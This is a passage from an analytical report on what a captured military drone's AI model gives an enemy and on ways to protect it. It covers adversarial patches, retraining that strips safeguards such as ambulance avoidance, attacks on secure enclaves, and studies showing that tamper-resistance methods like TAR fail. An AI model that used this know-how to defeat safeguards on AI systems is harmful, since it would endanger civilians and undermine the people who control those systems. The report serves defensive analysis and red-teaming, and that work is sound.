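Only the size of the fleet is likely to be public. The Pentagon doesn't publish what protection costs for any named drone, and the few prices in GAO's 2004 audit are for unnamed weapons. The chance of capture depends on where the drones fly, and total losses are a poor guide to it because many wrecks are useless to a captor. How much harm protection prevents depends on classified techniques and the captor's skill. The harm from a compromise is the hardest input to estimate. It includes drones the enemy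 shoots down because of what it learned, missions that commanders cancel, and the cost of redesigning the secret part.

The formula also assumes that the first capture does all the damage and that protection halves this damage however many drones the enemy gets. If protection instead has a 50 percent chance of holding completely in each capture, a second captured drone gives the enemy another try, and the break-even harm rises to about $250 million. But the formula also understates the value of protection by ignoring other weapons that share the drone's technology. Compromising a radar program used in three types of aircraft could easily do more harm than the drone's own fleet is worth.

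A larger fleet needs a larger harm to justify protection, because the total cost of protection keeps rising with fleet size even after the chance of at least one capture is close to 100 percent. But a compromise may also do more damage to a larger fleet. Per drone, the break-even harm falls from $1.9 million in a fleet of 100 to $1.2 million in a fleet of 1,000. A service could accept that figure for a Reaper, but it is absurd for a $35,000 attack drone, where leaving the secret off makes more sense.

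The example also shows how a manager's reasonable decision can be wrong for the Pentagon. Suppose the drones serve for 20 years and the manager cares only about captures in the first four. Each drone's chance of capture falls to 0.2 percent, the chance of at least one capture falls to 18 percent, and the break-even harm rises to about $660 million. If a compromise would cost $400 million, protection is worth buying from the Pentagon's point of view but not from the manager's. Many managers leave before the first drone reaches a war, so the real gap between their incentives and the Pentagon's may be wider.

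Protection also has to be worth more than whatever else the money could buy. Here, $60 million would buy two more Reapers at the low end of their price, so the choice is between 100 protected drones and 102 unprotected ones. The two extra drones would be visible on the flight line and in the annual report to Congress, but they are probably the worse purchase if the secret is valuable and will last.

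### How well the evidence supports the claim

Drone programs almost certainly spend more on flight performance than on capture resistance, but this is a weak finding because any sensible program would do the same.

GAO's anti-tamper audits, the Predator's video link and the long absence of cybersecurity from key requirements are good evidence that managers have had reasons to put protection behind performance, and that some did. But most of this evidence predates the 2015 directive, and two of the three cases concern security problems other than capture. The pressure to deliver quickly continues. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) describes another Pentagon effort to speed up weapons buying.

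It is much less certain that the Pentagon spends too little on capture resistance. Underinvestment is more likely than not for expensive drones with long-lived secrets, especially secrets that other weapons share, because avoiding even a modest loss of the fleet's value would justify substantial protection. This judgment deserves at most moderate confidence because it rests on incentives and a hypothetical calculation. The Pentagon probably doesn't underinvest in protecting cheap drones with few secrets. It could test for underinvestment using its own damage assessments and program budgets, but publishing them would reveal to an enemy which drones are worth capturing.

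## What a captured AI model gives its captor

The harm from losing a captured drone is hard to estimate, and an AI model aboard can increase it. A model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, are stored in a computer file. A captor who can read that file has the same model as every other drone carrying that version, and can make more copies without a factory.

### Models aboard and models on the ground

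AI models on drones mostly do three jobs. For target recognition, a detector model finds objects in each video frame and gives each a category and a confidence between 0 and 1. For visual navigation, software compares the camera's view with stored pictures of the ground, so the drone can find its way when an enemy jams satellite signals. For terminal guidance, software keeps the drone pointed at its target during the last stretch of flight. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* lists much the same tasks, but adds that an operator still has to do things like identify the target or retrain the model for unfamiliar surroundings.

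Some of this software is very simple. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes the terminal guidance on the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone made of foam and plywood. The operator locks onto a target, and the software then tracks it as a moving, contrasting shape without identifying it. A captor would therefore learn little about what Russia wants to hit.

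Detectors can be small enough to fit on an old phone. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a study of car detection from above, used one that takes up 241 megabytes and another that takes up 5.

Larger models usually stay on the ground. Ukraine uses AI to analyze drone footage and to extract intelligence from sound and text, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Russian developers adapt large language models for government and military use. These models can run at a headquarters or in a data center, so they aren't captured with the drone.

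Designers decide how much of a drone's AI runs on the aircraft, where a captor could recover it. The maker of Russia's Orion, a large surveillance and strike drone, says that AI helps the operator at a workstation on the ground. Ukrainian specialists who examined downed Orions found little of the computing hardware that AI would need on board, so a wrecked Orion probably contains no model worth stealing. Another Russian company, ZALA Aero, moved its image analysis from the ground onto the aircraft to interpret video during the flight. This makes its drones more useful, but it also means that a captor can learn more from a wreck.

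Jamming gives designers a strong reason to put AI models aboard drones. Russia's V2U attack drone at first carried a modem for mobile-phone networks. By late 2025 Ukraine was recovering V2Us without one, and the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov counted at least three, according to Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*. A drone like this has no communication link to jam, but everything it needs to navigate and choose a target is inside it when it lands, and nobody can send it a command to erase anything.

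### Russian drones in Ukrainian laboratories

Ukraine's military intelligence service published its examination of the V2U in June 2025. The service called the drone's ability to search for and select targets on its own the "key feature", Hubina (2025) reported in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*. The drone's computer was built around a Jetson Orin, a small module that the American company Nvidia sells for robots and video analysis. A Chinese 128-gigabyte drive held images for navigation, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). That drive could hold more than 500 copies of the larger detector that Wang and colleagues used.

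Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* is more cautious about the V2U's abilities. It describes recognizing armored vehicles and howitzers as very achievable, but only if the developers trained the model well, which a parts list can't show.

Bondar reports that the V2U's software includes a trained version of YOLOv5, an object detector that anyone can download. Analysis of recovered software also suggested plans for a cargo version. This suggests that Ukrainian specialists could read at least some of the software, though it is unclear whether they had to break any protection first.

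Other examinations have established less. In June 2025 Ukrainian forces shot down a Shahed-136 from the new MS series, and specialists found an infrared camera and a Jetson Orin module inside (Khrystoforov, 2025, *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*). In August 2026 they found the same module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine says only that its presence "may indicate" the use of AI (*War&Sanctions*, 2026). This caution is sensible because the module can process video without an AI model.

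The most detailed public account is about a later version of the Molniya. On July 6, 2026, one exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. It was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The New York Times investigated the attack, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes its findings. Operators had sent the drone toward the gas station, but its onboard software was supposed to pick the exact target, probably a propane tank.

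Ukrainian officials said the drone's Jetson module was not encrypted, so examiners could see the terrain images loaded for navigation and code that showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* that modules from intact test drones were also unencrypted. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Nvidia's confirmation supports the Ukrainian account of the hardware, but the account of what was stored on it comes from Ukrainian officials and the experts who worked with them.

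Russia may have expected the warhead to destroy the computer. Some of the AI-equipped Molniyas failed to explode, however, and stayed largely intact.

None of these accounts reports that Ukraine copied a Russian model, ran it on other hardware or retrained it. Ukraine probably could have copied the Molniya's model, because developers normally store a detector's weights on the same drive as the list of categories, and anyone who can read the list can usually copy the weights. If it did, it would have good reason to keep quiet, since Russia could change the model once it found out.

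Reading drone software is routine in the war in Ukraine. In *Що бачить російський дрон* ("What a Russian drone sees"), Матюшенко describes a hidden Ukrainian workshop where specialists study the design, software and radio frequencies of Russian drones almost nonstop.

All of these weapons are Russian, so they don't show how well an American drone would protect its model. The public record doesn't make clear whether anyone has extracted an AI model from a captured American weapon. An American program that listed its model as critical program information would at least have to plan how to protect it, which the Molniya's builders apparently did not do.

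### An exact copy

Iran had the RQ-170's coating but not the process for making it. The captor of an AI model would also find it hard to reconstruct the training process from the weights, but doesn't need to, because the weights are enough to run and copy the model. Copying a 241-megabyte model takes a few seconds, and every copy works as well as the original. Sending the model to an ally is also much easier than shipping a drone.

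The captor also needs the software that prepares the camera's images and interprets the model's output. A drone that chooses its own targets must carry that software too. Developers often convert a model into a form that runs fast on one kind of chip, which can make it harder to retrain but not harder to run. The captor can easily buy a Jetson, which many resellers sell for a few hundred dollars.

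Drones of the same type usually carry the same model weights, because the owner would otherwise have to test many versions. A captor who finds a weakness in one drone's model has therefore found it in all of them. Airframes of the same type also share weaknesses, but the owner can replace a model much faster than a physical part such as a wing. If the owner knows about the capture, it can retrain the model and load the new version onto the whole fleet, perhaps within weeks.

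However, retraining may not remove the weakness. Wang and colleagues designed patterns to fool one detector, then tried them on a version trained further on new images. The patterns still worked much of the time. An owner who responds to a capture with a quick update could easily leave the captor's countermeasures working.

### Finding what the model misses

The easiest countermeasure is to hide what the model looks for, which requires no mathematics. Once Ukraine knew that the Molniya targeted propane tanks, it could tell gas stations to hide them. A captor who can run the model can also test it on photographs of the captor's own vehicles, to learn from what heights and angles the model recognizes them and which nets or decoys cause it to make errors.

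The weights make a more precise attack possible. Certain patterns, called adversarial patches, can make a detector overlook the object they are on. To design one, an attacker has to know how a small change in each part of the pattern affects the detector's confidence. A color patch of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 adjustable numbers. An attacker without the weights can only query the detector by giving it an image and seeing what comes out. Testing each number separately would take about 30,000 queries for each small improvement to the patch. An attacker with the weights can calculate the effect of all 30,000 numbers at once, in about the time a few queries take.

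Better querying methods need far fewer attempts than that, but still many. An enemy who meets the drone only in combat can make hardly any, because each one requires putting a vehicle under the drone and waiting to see whether it attacks. An enemy who captures a computer that still runs may be able to make many more attempts by feeding it images in a laboratory and watching the result, even if the weights can't be read.

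Wang and colleagues used civilian cars to measure how much having a detector's weights helps an attacker. They trained a detector on 780 images from a fixed camera above a side street, then put patches on the roofs of cars in 63 other images. They repeated the test with footage from a drone moving over a crowded parking lot. Some patches came from an attacker who had only the public model that the detector started from and the same training images. Others came from an attacker who also had the finished weights. The table gives the detector's average confidence that a car is there. Programmers usually ignore detections below 0.50.

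| Patch on the car | Side street | Parking lot, from a drone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Designed without the finished weights | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Designed with the finished weights | 0.14 | 0.43 |

A patch of random colors barely affected confidence in the drone footage, where it stayed at 0.93, so the designed patches lowered confidence because of their pattern. Having the weights made the patches stronger in both places. In the drone footage, it pushed average confidence below the usual cutoff, but the gain was modest and results varied widely from car to car.

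The experiment did not include an attacker who could only query the detector, so it doesn't measure the advantage of having the weights over querying. It also gave the attacker without the weights a head start, since an enemy facing a secret military model would not have the training images and might not know which public model it came from, if any. In another test, a patch made using the large detector lowered the confidence of a small one with a different design only from 0.66 to 0.55. Capturing the weights should therefore be most useful when no closely related model is public. If the V2U does use a version of YOLOv5, Ukraine could have prepared fairly good patches by downloading the original.

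Patches also have to work outdoors. When Wang and colleagues printed patches designed without the finished weights and fixed them to real cars, the side-street detector's average confidence was 0.38, almost the same as in the digital test. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) warns that distance, viewing angle, haze and changing light can weaken a printed pattern seen from the air. An infrared camera like the one on the new Shahed would add to the difficulty, because it detects heat and is mostly unaffected by printed colors. An army can judge a patch only by whether its vehicles survive, and it may never know whether the drone missed a tank because of the patch.

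### What the weights save

Training a detector requires images in which a person has labeled each object. The company Enabled Intelligence plans to use 500,000 hours of drone video from the war in Ukraine to train targeting models, according to Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*. Labeling one frame per minute of that video, at ten seconds a frame, would take more than 40 years of full-time work. Software can do part of the labeling, so the real figure should be lower. A captor who copies the finished weights gets much of the benefit of that work without doing it.

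The captor saves much less on computing. A few ordinary graphics processors can train a detector small enough for a drone, probably within days, whereas training the largest language models takes huge data centers. Any country that can build a military drone can afford those processors.

A captor can also often get most of the same capability from public models. Before Wang and colleagues trained their detector on the side street, it recognized the cars there with an average confidence of 0.83. Training on the 780 labeled images, with artificially added effects such as rain and fog, raised that to 0.96. Stolen weights therefore save a captor little work on ordinary objects in daylight, but much more when training images are rare, such as those of missile launchers under camouflage or vehicles seen in infrared at night.

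Those rare examples may be of limited use to the captor, because an enemy's target-recognition model is trained to find the captor's own equipment. If Iran extracted an American model that recognized Iranian missile launchers, it could use the model to improve its camouflage but would have little use for it in its own attacks. Navigation and terminal guidance don't have this problem, since they work the same way for either side. A target-recognition model could also be valuable to a third country whose enemies use the same equipment, so the captor could trade it.

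Russia would probably need a stolen model less than most countries would. Its defense ministry gives drone developers access to data on the combat use of drones, including video for training AI, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*. A country or militia with no such archive would gain more from the same model.

### New targets for an old model

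A captor who wants the model to find different targets can train it further on labeled images of them. Developers constantly retrain their own models this way. According to Bondar, the Russian company that makes the Orion sells a system, Mushtra-E, that retrains neural networks at air bases and in the field, using images from the customer's own drones. Russian developers have also built military applications on models that American, French and Chinese companies published for anyone to download. Adapting a captured model would take much the same skills.

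Further training preserves most of what a model has already learned. A detector trained to pick out vehicles under trees, at odd angles and through smoke has learned features that vehicles share, so a captor could probably teach it a new type of vehicle with fewer examples than training from scratch would need. The captor still has to collect and label those examples. With plenty of them, a public detector trained on the same examples may do nearly as well as the stolen one.

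Retraining can also remove limits that the original owner built in. If the developers trained a model to recognize ambulances so that the drone would avoid them, a captor could retrain it to treat ambulances as ordinary trucks, and nothing in the weights would prevent this. If the limit is a rule in the surrounding software, such as a list of forbidden categories or a requirement that an operator confirm each target, a captor who can edit that software can delete the rule without changing the weights.

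## Ways to protect an AI model that may be captured

A captor must read a model's weights to copy or retrain it, so the most direct defense is to make the weights unreadable. Other defenses are meant to make the stolen model hard to retrain or soon out of date if the captor does read them.

### Encrypted weights and a key that vanishes

Encrypting the Molniya's model would have required very little from its builders. The drone's drive would hold only a scrambled copy of the weights, and the crew would load the key before takeoff into memory that loses its contents without power. At startup, the computer would use the key to decrypt the weights into its working memory, where they would stay for the flight. Decrypting a 241-megabyte detector might take a second or two. If a crash cut the power, the key and the decrypted weights would normally disappear within moments, leaving the captor with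 only the scrambled file.

The weights are exposed while the model runs. A neural network multiplies numbers from the image by its weights, and an ordinary processor can't do that while the weights are encrypted. Techniques for computing on encrypted data are far too slow to interpret live video on a small drone. If a drone lands gently with charge left in its battery, a captor who reaches it in time may find the decrypted weights still in memory. Chilling the memory can preserve them for longer, as it does with encryption keys.

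The computer can also erase the key and the weights when it detects a capture. Erasing the model by mistake may do less harm than erasing flight software, because many drones can fly home without their target-recognition model. Designers could therefore set a sensitive trigger, such as ten minutes without a link. But a drone like the V2U, which navigates by camera, might get lost if the computer also erased its navigation software.

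A brief power failure in flight would wipe the key too, leaving the drone without its model for the rest of the mission. A backup battery prevents this, but it also keeps the key in memory after a crash. Giving every drone its own key doesn't help much, since all the drones carry the same weights and the captor needs to decrypt only one copy.

### Secure processors and their physical weaknesses

To protect weights during use, designers can run the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that keeps its code and data separate from the rest of the machine. Server versions also encrypt their data in main memory. The environment can issue a signed statement that it is running the right code, so an owner could release the key that decrypts the weights only to an unaltered computer. According to *Physical and Software Based Fault Injection Attacks Against TEEs in Mobile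 Devices* (2024), a survey, these environments differ widely in how they implement basic security ideas. A buyer can't assume that two products offer the same protection.

In fall 2025, researchers published three attacks on the server versions, each requiring physical access to the machine. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Battering RAM and WireTap worked on computers with an older generation of memory, while TEE.fail also worked on the newer one. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe equipment that a hobbyist could build for less than $1,000, where earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD machines, including fully updated Intel ones. With those keys, they could pass the security check for Nvidia's protected AI processors while running the work without any protection.

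The TEE.fail attack on secure enclaves takes about three minutes once the attacker controls the core of the operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). That requirement would stop many intruders in a data center, but a laboratory with a captured computer can spend months trying to meet it.

A quick fix is unlikely. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the same design choice: the processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory address in the same way, which leaves patterns. Changing this requires new hardware, and the paper considers it unrealistic to wait for that as of 2026. Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will stop physical attacks, and SC Media reported that neither company planned a fix. Their position is reasonable for a guarded data center, but a drone's designers have to plan for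 an attacker who has the hardware in hand.

Some users now check that a machine is in a secure building before they trust it with secrets. A similar check on a drone could at most stop the owner from sending it a new key after capture. It couldn't take back the key the drone was already using.

An older Intel design resisted these attacks, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that the newer design gave up some security to protect up to a terabyte. A large language model needs that much memory, but a 241-megabyte detector would fit within the old limit. Makers of drone computers could perhaps return to the stronger method, but it slowed the processor, and they would have to extend it to the graphics hardware that runs most detectors.

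None of the three attacks targeted a drone's computer. A Jetson's memory chips are soldered in place, which makes some attacks harder than on servers, which use removable memory modules. But the survey of mobile devices covers physical attacks on chips closer to those in drones, so there is little reason to think drones are immune. A timeline on the site Unmitigated Risk also lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights directly from protected memory.

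A secure processor is still worth having if the key is lost when the power goes off. The captor then needs a computer that is still running and people who can attack it before the battery dies. A front-line unit that finds a drone in a field will rarely have both.

### Training a model to resist retraining

Companies that publish a language model's weights can't get them back, much as a drone's owner can't get back the weights on a captured drone. Some researchers therefore try to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. They have tested these methods on language models, but no comparable public test on a targeting model is known.

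Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a method called TAR. During training, they repeatedly simulated an attacker who fine-tunes the model to recover forbidden knowledge, then adjusted the weights so that the attack would work less well. The method looks for weights *θ* that minimize

*λ*<sub>1</sub> × average of *L*<sub>tamper</sub>(attack(*θ*)) + *λ*<sub>2</sub> × *L*<sub>retain</sub>(*θ*)

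Here attack(*θ*) is the model after a simulated attack. The first loss is large if that model has recovered the forbidden knowledge, and the second is large if the protected model has lost its ordinary abilities. The two *λ* values set the balance between the two losses.

The researchers then attacked the protected models in up to 26 ways, usually with 500 steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to multiple-choice questions on three dangerous subjects. Guessing would score 25%.

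| Subject | Unprotected model | TAR, before attacks | TAR, average after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

The protection lowered scores on harmless subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for a model that has to be accurate.

TAR also turned out to be fragile. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran the original attacks on TAR and a similar method, RepNoise, with the training examples in a different random order. That change alone made each method's protection fail in some runs. Small changes to the attack settings or the wording of the test prompts also weakened the protection. Qi and colleagues accepted that such methods may still make attacks harder, but concluded that the original tests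 had made the methods look more durable than they were.

An attacker may not need to retrain a language model to make it comply with harmful requests. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and SEAM, a newer method meant to ruin a model if someone fine-tunes it for harmful purposes. Simple, well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from mostly below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a conference paper, likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance.

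### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Knowledge is harder to get out of a model that never learned it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from their training text, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. A keyword search cleared more than 90 percent of the documents as safe to keep. In the two-stage version of the filter, a small AI model then examined the others, using less than 1 percent of the computing that training needed. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

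They then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the missing material, in 10,000 steps. The models still substantially resisted learning it, and lasted more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, which would cost perhaps $100 to rent. A state laboratory could afford to continue for months, so the test shows a big improvement over earlier methods but doesn't show that the protection would withstand a government's attack.

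The filtered models could also use dangerous information when it was in the prompt. No defense in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with such prompts. The team tried training models on false biology, but found no convincing evidence that this worked better than filtering alone.

Newer methods remove knowledge more precisely. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens about medicine from the training data instead of whole documents. For their largest models, this slowed learning of the subject by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing, and the effect grew with model size. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes steering unwanted knowledge into a particular set of weights during training, so that developers can delete those weights afterwards. Recovering the knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as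 with a method that suppresses knowledge after training.

Other researchers doubt that these protections will be enough. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail when attackers can use any method of altering a model.

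Filtering the training data suits a targeting model badly, because the model needs to recognize military vehicles. A chatbot's developers lose little by leaving out how to make a biological weapon, since the chatbot doesn't need to know that. The developers of a targeting model could leave out pictures of their own side's tanks, so that a captor would have to teach the model to find them. But the model then couldn't recognize those tanks to avoid attacking them, and a captor could easily photograph some tanks to train it.

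Tamirisa and colleagues assume that an attacker won't use a large fraction of the computing that went into the original model, because with that much the attacker could train a new one. Within that limit, a defense for a large language model could still cost millions of dollars to defeat. But even if a small detector resisted retraining perfectly, the captor could train a replacement with a few days of computing, after collecting labeled images. The defense also would not stop a captor from running the model unchanged to design countermeasures.

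### A smaller model, replaced often

An owner can limit what a captor gets by loading only the model the mission needs. A drone sent to find missile launchers in a desert does not need to recognize ships, or launchers in snow. A narrow model is also smaller, and may run on a cheaper computer. But a captor can tell more clearly from its list of targets what the owner is looking for that week. The owner must also test every version, and the drone won't recognize anything unexpected.

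After a loss, the owner can replace the model on the remaining drones. This protects the fleet if the new model arrives before the captor's countermeasures do. Suppose the protection on the captured computer lasts *P* days, the captor then needs *C* days to design countermeasures and get them to troops, and the owner needs *R* days to notice the loss and replace the model. The fleet is exposed for

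*R* − (*P* + *C*)

days, or not at all if the result is negative. If replacement takes 45 days and the captor's work takes 30, an unencrypted model leaves the fleet exposed for 15 days. Encryption that holds for three weeks would close the gap entirely. These numbers are invented, but they show how a modest delay can be enough when the owner can replace the secret quickly.

The calculation assumes that the new model doesn't share the old one's weaknesses, but a hurriedly retrained model might. Owners would therefore be wise to keep a tested model of a different design in reserve.

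In a long war, replacing the model after every loss isn't practical. A fleet that flies 20 drone missions a day, each with a 1 percent chance of capture, has one drone captured every five days on average. The owner would do better to replace the model on a schedule, whether or not it knows of a loss.

Frequent updates give an enemy another way to attack. Unidentified hackers broke into the servers that distribute "1001", Russian software for turning consumer drones into military ones, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. They showed false messages on operators' terminals and then disabled the distribution system. The developers said the software itself was intact, but advised operators to disconnect their terminals. Altering a model on its way to the fleet would do more damage than stealing one from a wreck, so each drone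 needs to check a new model's digital signature before accepting it.

### Malicious code in Ukrainian drones

Ukraine reportedly protects some drones by making them dangerous to reuse. *Ukraine's Trojan Horse Drones* (McNabb, 2025) and other articles from April 2025 describe Ukrainian drones that carry malicious code meant for whoever captures them. According to Xataka On, the code can damage USB ports, block attempts to install new software, and show Ukraine where a drone's new operator is. The aims include preventing reuse and hindering the study of captured drones, according to a Euromaidan Press summary of a *Forbes* article.

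The evidence is thin. It includes a Reddit video that Russian soldiers purportedly filmed, iHLS reported. The idea is technically plausible, but the video can't show how many drones carry the code or how often it works. Ukraine also benefits if Russian soldiers merely believe the story and leave captured drones alone.

Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine using drones loaded with malware to disrupt Russian operations* suggests that malware could slow Russia's development of defenses by disabling drones or test equipment during examination. This would work best against a front-line workshop that plugs a drone into an ordinary laptop. A careful laboratory would use an isolated computer, or remove the memory chips and read them without running the code. Malware therefore gives an AI model little protection against a state laboratory, though it adds almost no weight and could stop soldiers from immediately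 reusing a captured drone. It also endangers the owner's mechanics if they trigger it by mistake.

### SABER and RAND's security levels

The Pentagon has begun funding tests of AI on drones and ground vehicles. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds its riskier research, runs the Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) program. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers have demonstrated adversarial patches, model theft and other attacks mostly under controlled conditions, so the risks to AI systems on a battlefield "remain largely unknown".

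DARPA's SABER program is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack drones and ground vehicles that the military could field within one to three years. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month program with four stages of experiments. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells bidders to assume that drones carry small recognition models and no large generative ones. It also says that the program "is not interested in defense", although the red team will share its findings with the defenders.

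SABER could roughly measure how much capturing a drone helps an enemy defeat its AI, which drone owners badly need to know. The program's red team will attack with different levels of access, from full knowledge of the system to almost none. An enemy who has captured a drone and read its model would have close to full knowledge, so comparing the results at the two extremes would show roughly how much the capture helped. However, much of the program is secret, and DARPA must approve any publication.

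DARPA planned to start the SABER program in early November 2025, but the known contracts came later. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (SAM Daily, 2026) lists a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems dated February 1, 2026, and BidPulsar lists a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin that month. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The three contracts total about $12.6 million, less than half the price of one Reaper. BAE's contract runs until January 31, 2028 (HigherGov, 2026). No results appear to be public yet.

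The best-known study of protecting weights, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, covers a different situation, the theft of the most advanced AI models. It identifies 38 methods of attack and defines five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The RAND report considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states.

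RAND's levels remain in use. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend them to the techniques behind AI models, adding new levels without replacing the old ones. They consider weights easier to protect than techniques because an organization can keep weights on a few secured servers. The owner of an autonomous drone can't do this because the drone has to carry its model into enemy territory. RAND's approach suits models that stay at headquarters, which is a good reason to keep as many there as possible.

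Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that a model's weights can reveal some of the techniques used to build it. If a contractor used an unusual method to make a detector small and fast, a captor might learn from the weights how to build better detectors. The captor would keep that knowledge even if the model on the remaining drones were replaced.

### Which lessons from drones apply to models

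GAO's auditors found that adding anti-tamper protection late could be expensive, and the same seems to be true of language models. *DETER* (2026), a paper on building in tamper resistance during initial training, cites work in which safeguards introduced earlier generally survived later fine-tuning better. Developers who want to filter a finished model's training data must retrain it from scratch. This could cost many millions of dollars for a large language model but may take days for a small detector, so a drone program that starts late loses much less.

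Encryption is expensive to add late if the drone's computer has nowhere safe to keep the key. A programmer can encrypt a file of weights in an afternoon, but engineers must then design a new board to hold the key and repeat the board's tests, just as they would to make room for a coating.

Delay is the realistic aim for models too. Qi and colleagues compare model safeguards to safes with a TL-15 rating, which means that an expert with common tools needs at least 15 minutes to get in. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines a model's resistance in a similar way, as the number of fine-tuning steps *t* an attacker needs to bring the model's error on the attacker's task down to a chosen level *ε*:

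*τ* = the smallest *t* for which *L*(*θ<sub>t</sub>*) ≤ *ε*

*L* is the average error and *θ<sub>t</sub>* are the weights after *t* steps. Removing information from the weights does not guarantee that *τ* will be large, because a model that contains nothing about a subject may still learn it quickly.

The delays differ greatly in length, however. Fine-tuning takes time, but the captor can shorten it by buying more processors. After a failed attempt, the captor can also make another copy of the model and try again, whereas a laboratory can't replace a flight computer it has ruined. Protection that keeps the captor from making the first copy is therefore worth more than anything trained into the model.

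After losing a drone, the owner can replace the AI model across its fleet, which it can't do with the drones' shape or coating. However, the captor can still study and retrain the old model.

As with drones, flight tests show how well a model finds tanks but not how well it would resist a captor. Red teams can measure that resistance before any model is captured. This costs less than testing a coating, because they can attack thousands of copies without destroying any hardware. *TamperBench* (2026) applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 language models with one set of tools. It also describes a "crisis" in the field, because researchers use different attacks and measures of success, so their results are hard to compare. A good score covers only the attacks that testers tried, as the history of TAR shows.

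Developers often don't run such tests even though they can. *Open Technical Problems* found only one leading open-weight language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developers had reported deliberately fine-tuning it for harmful purposes before release to see what an attacker could achieve. Developers of open-weight models know that strangers will have the weights from the first day. Developers of a drone's model have even less incentive to run these tests, because they can hope it is never captured.
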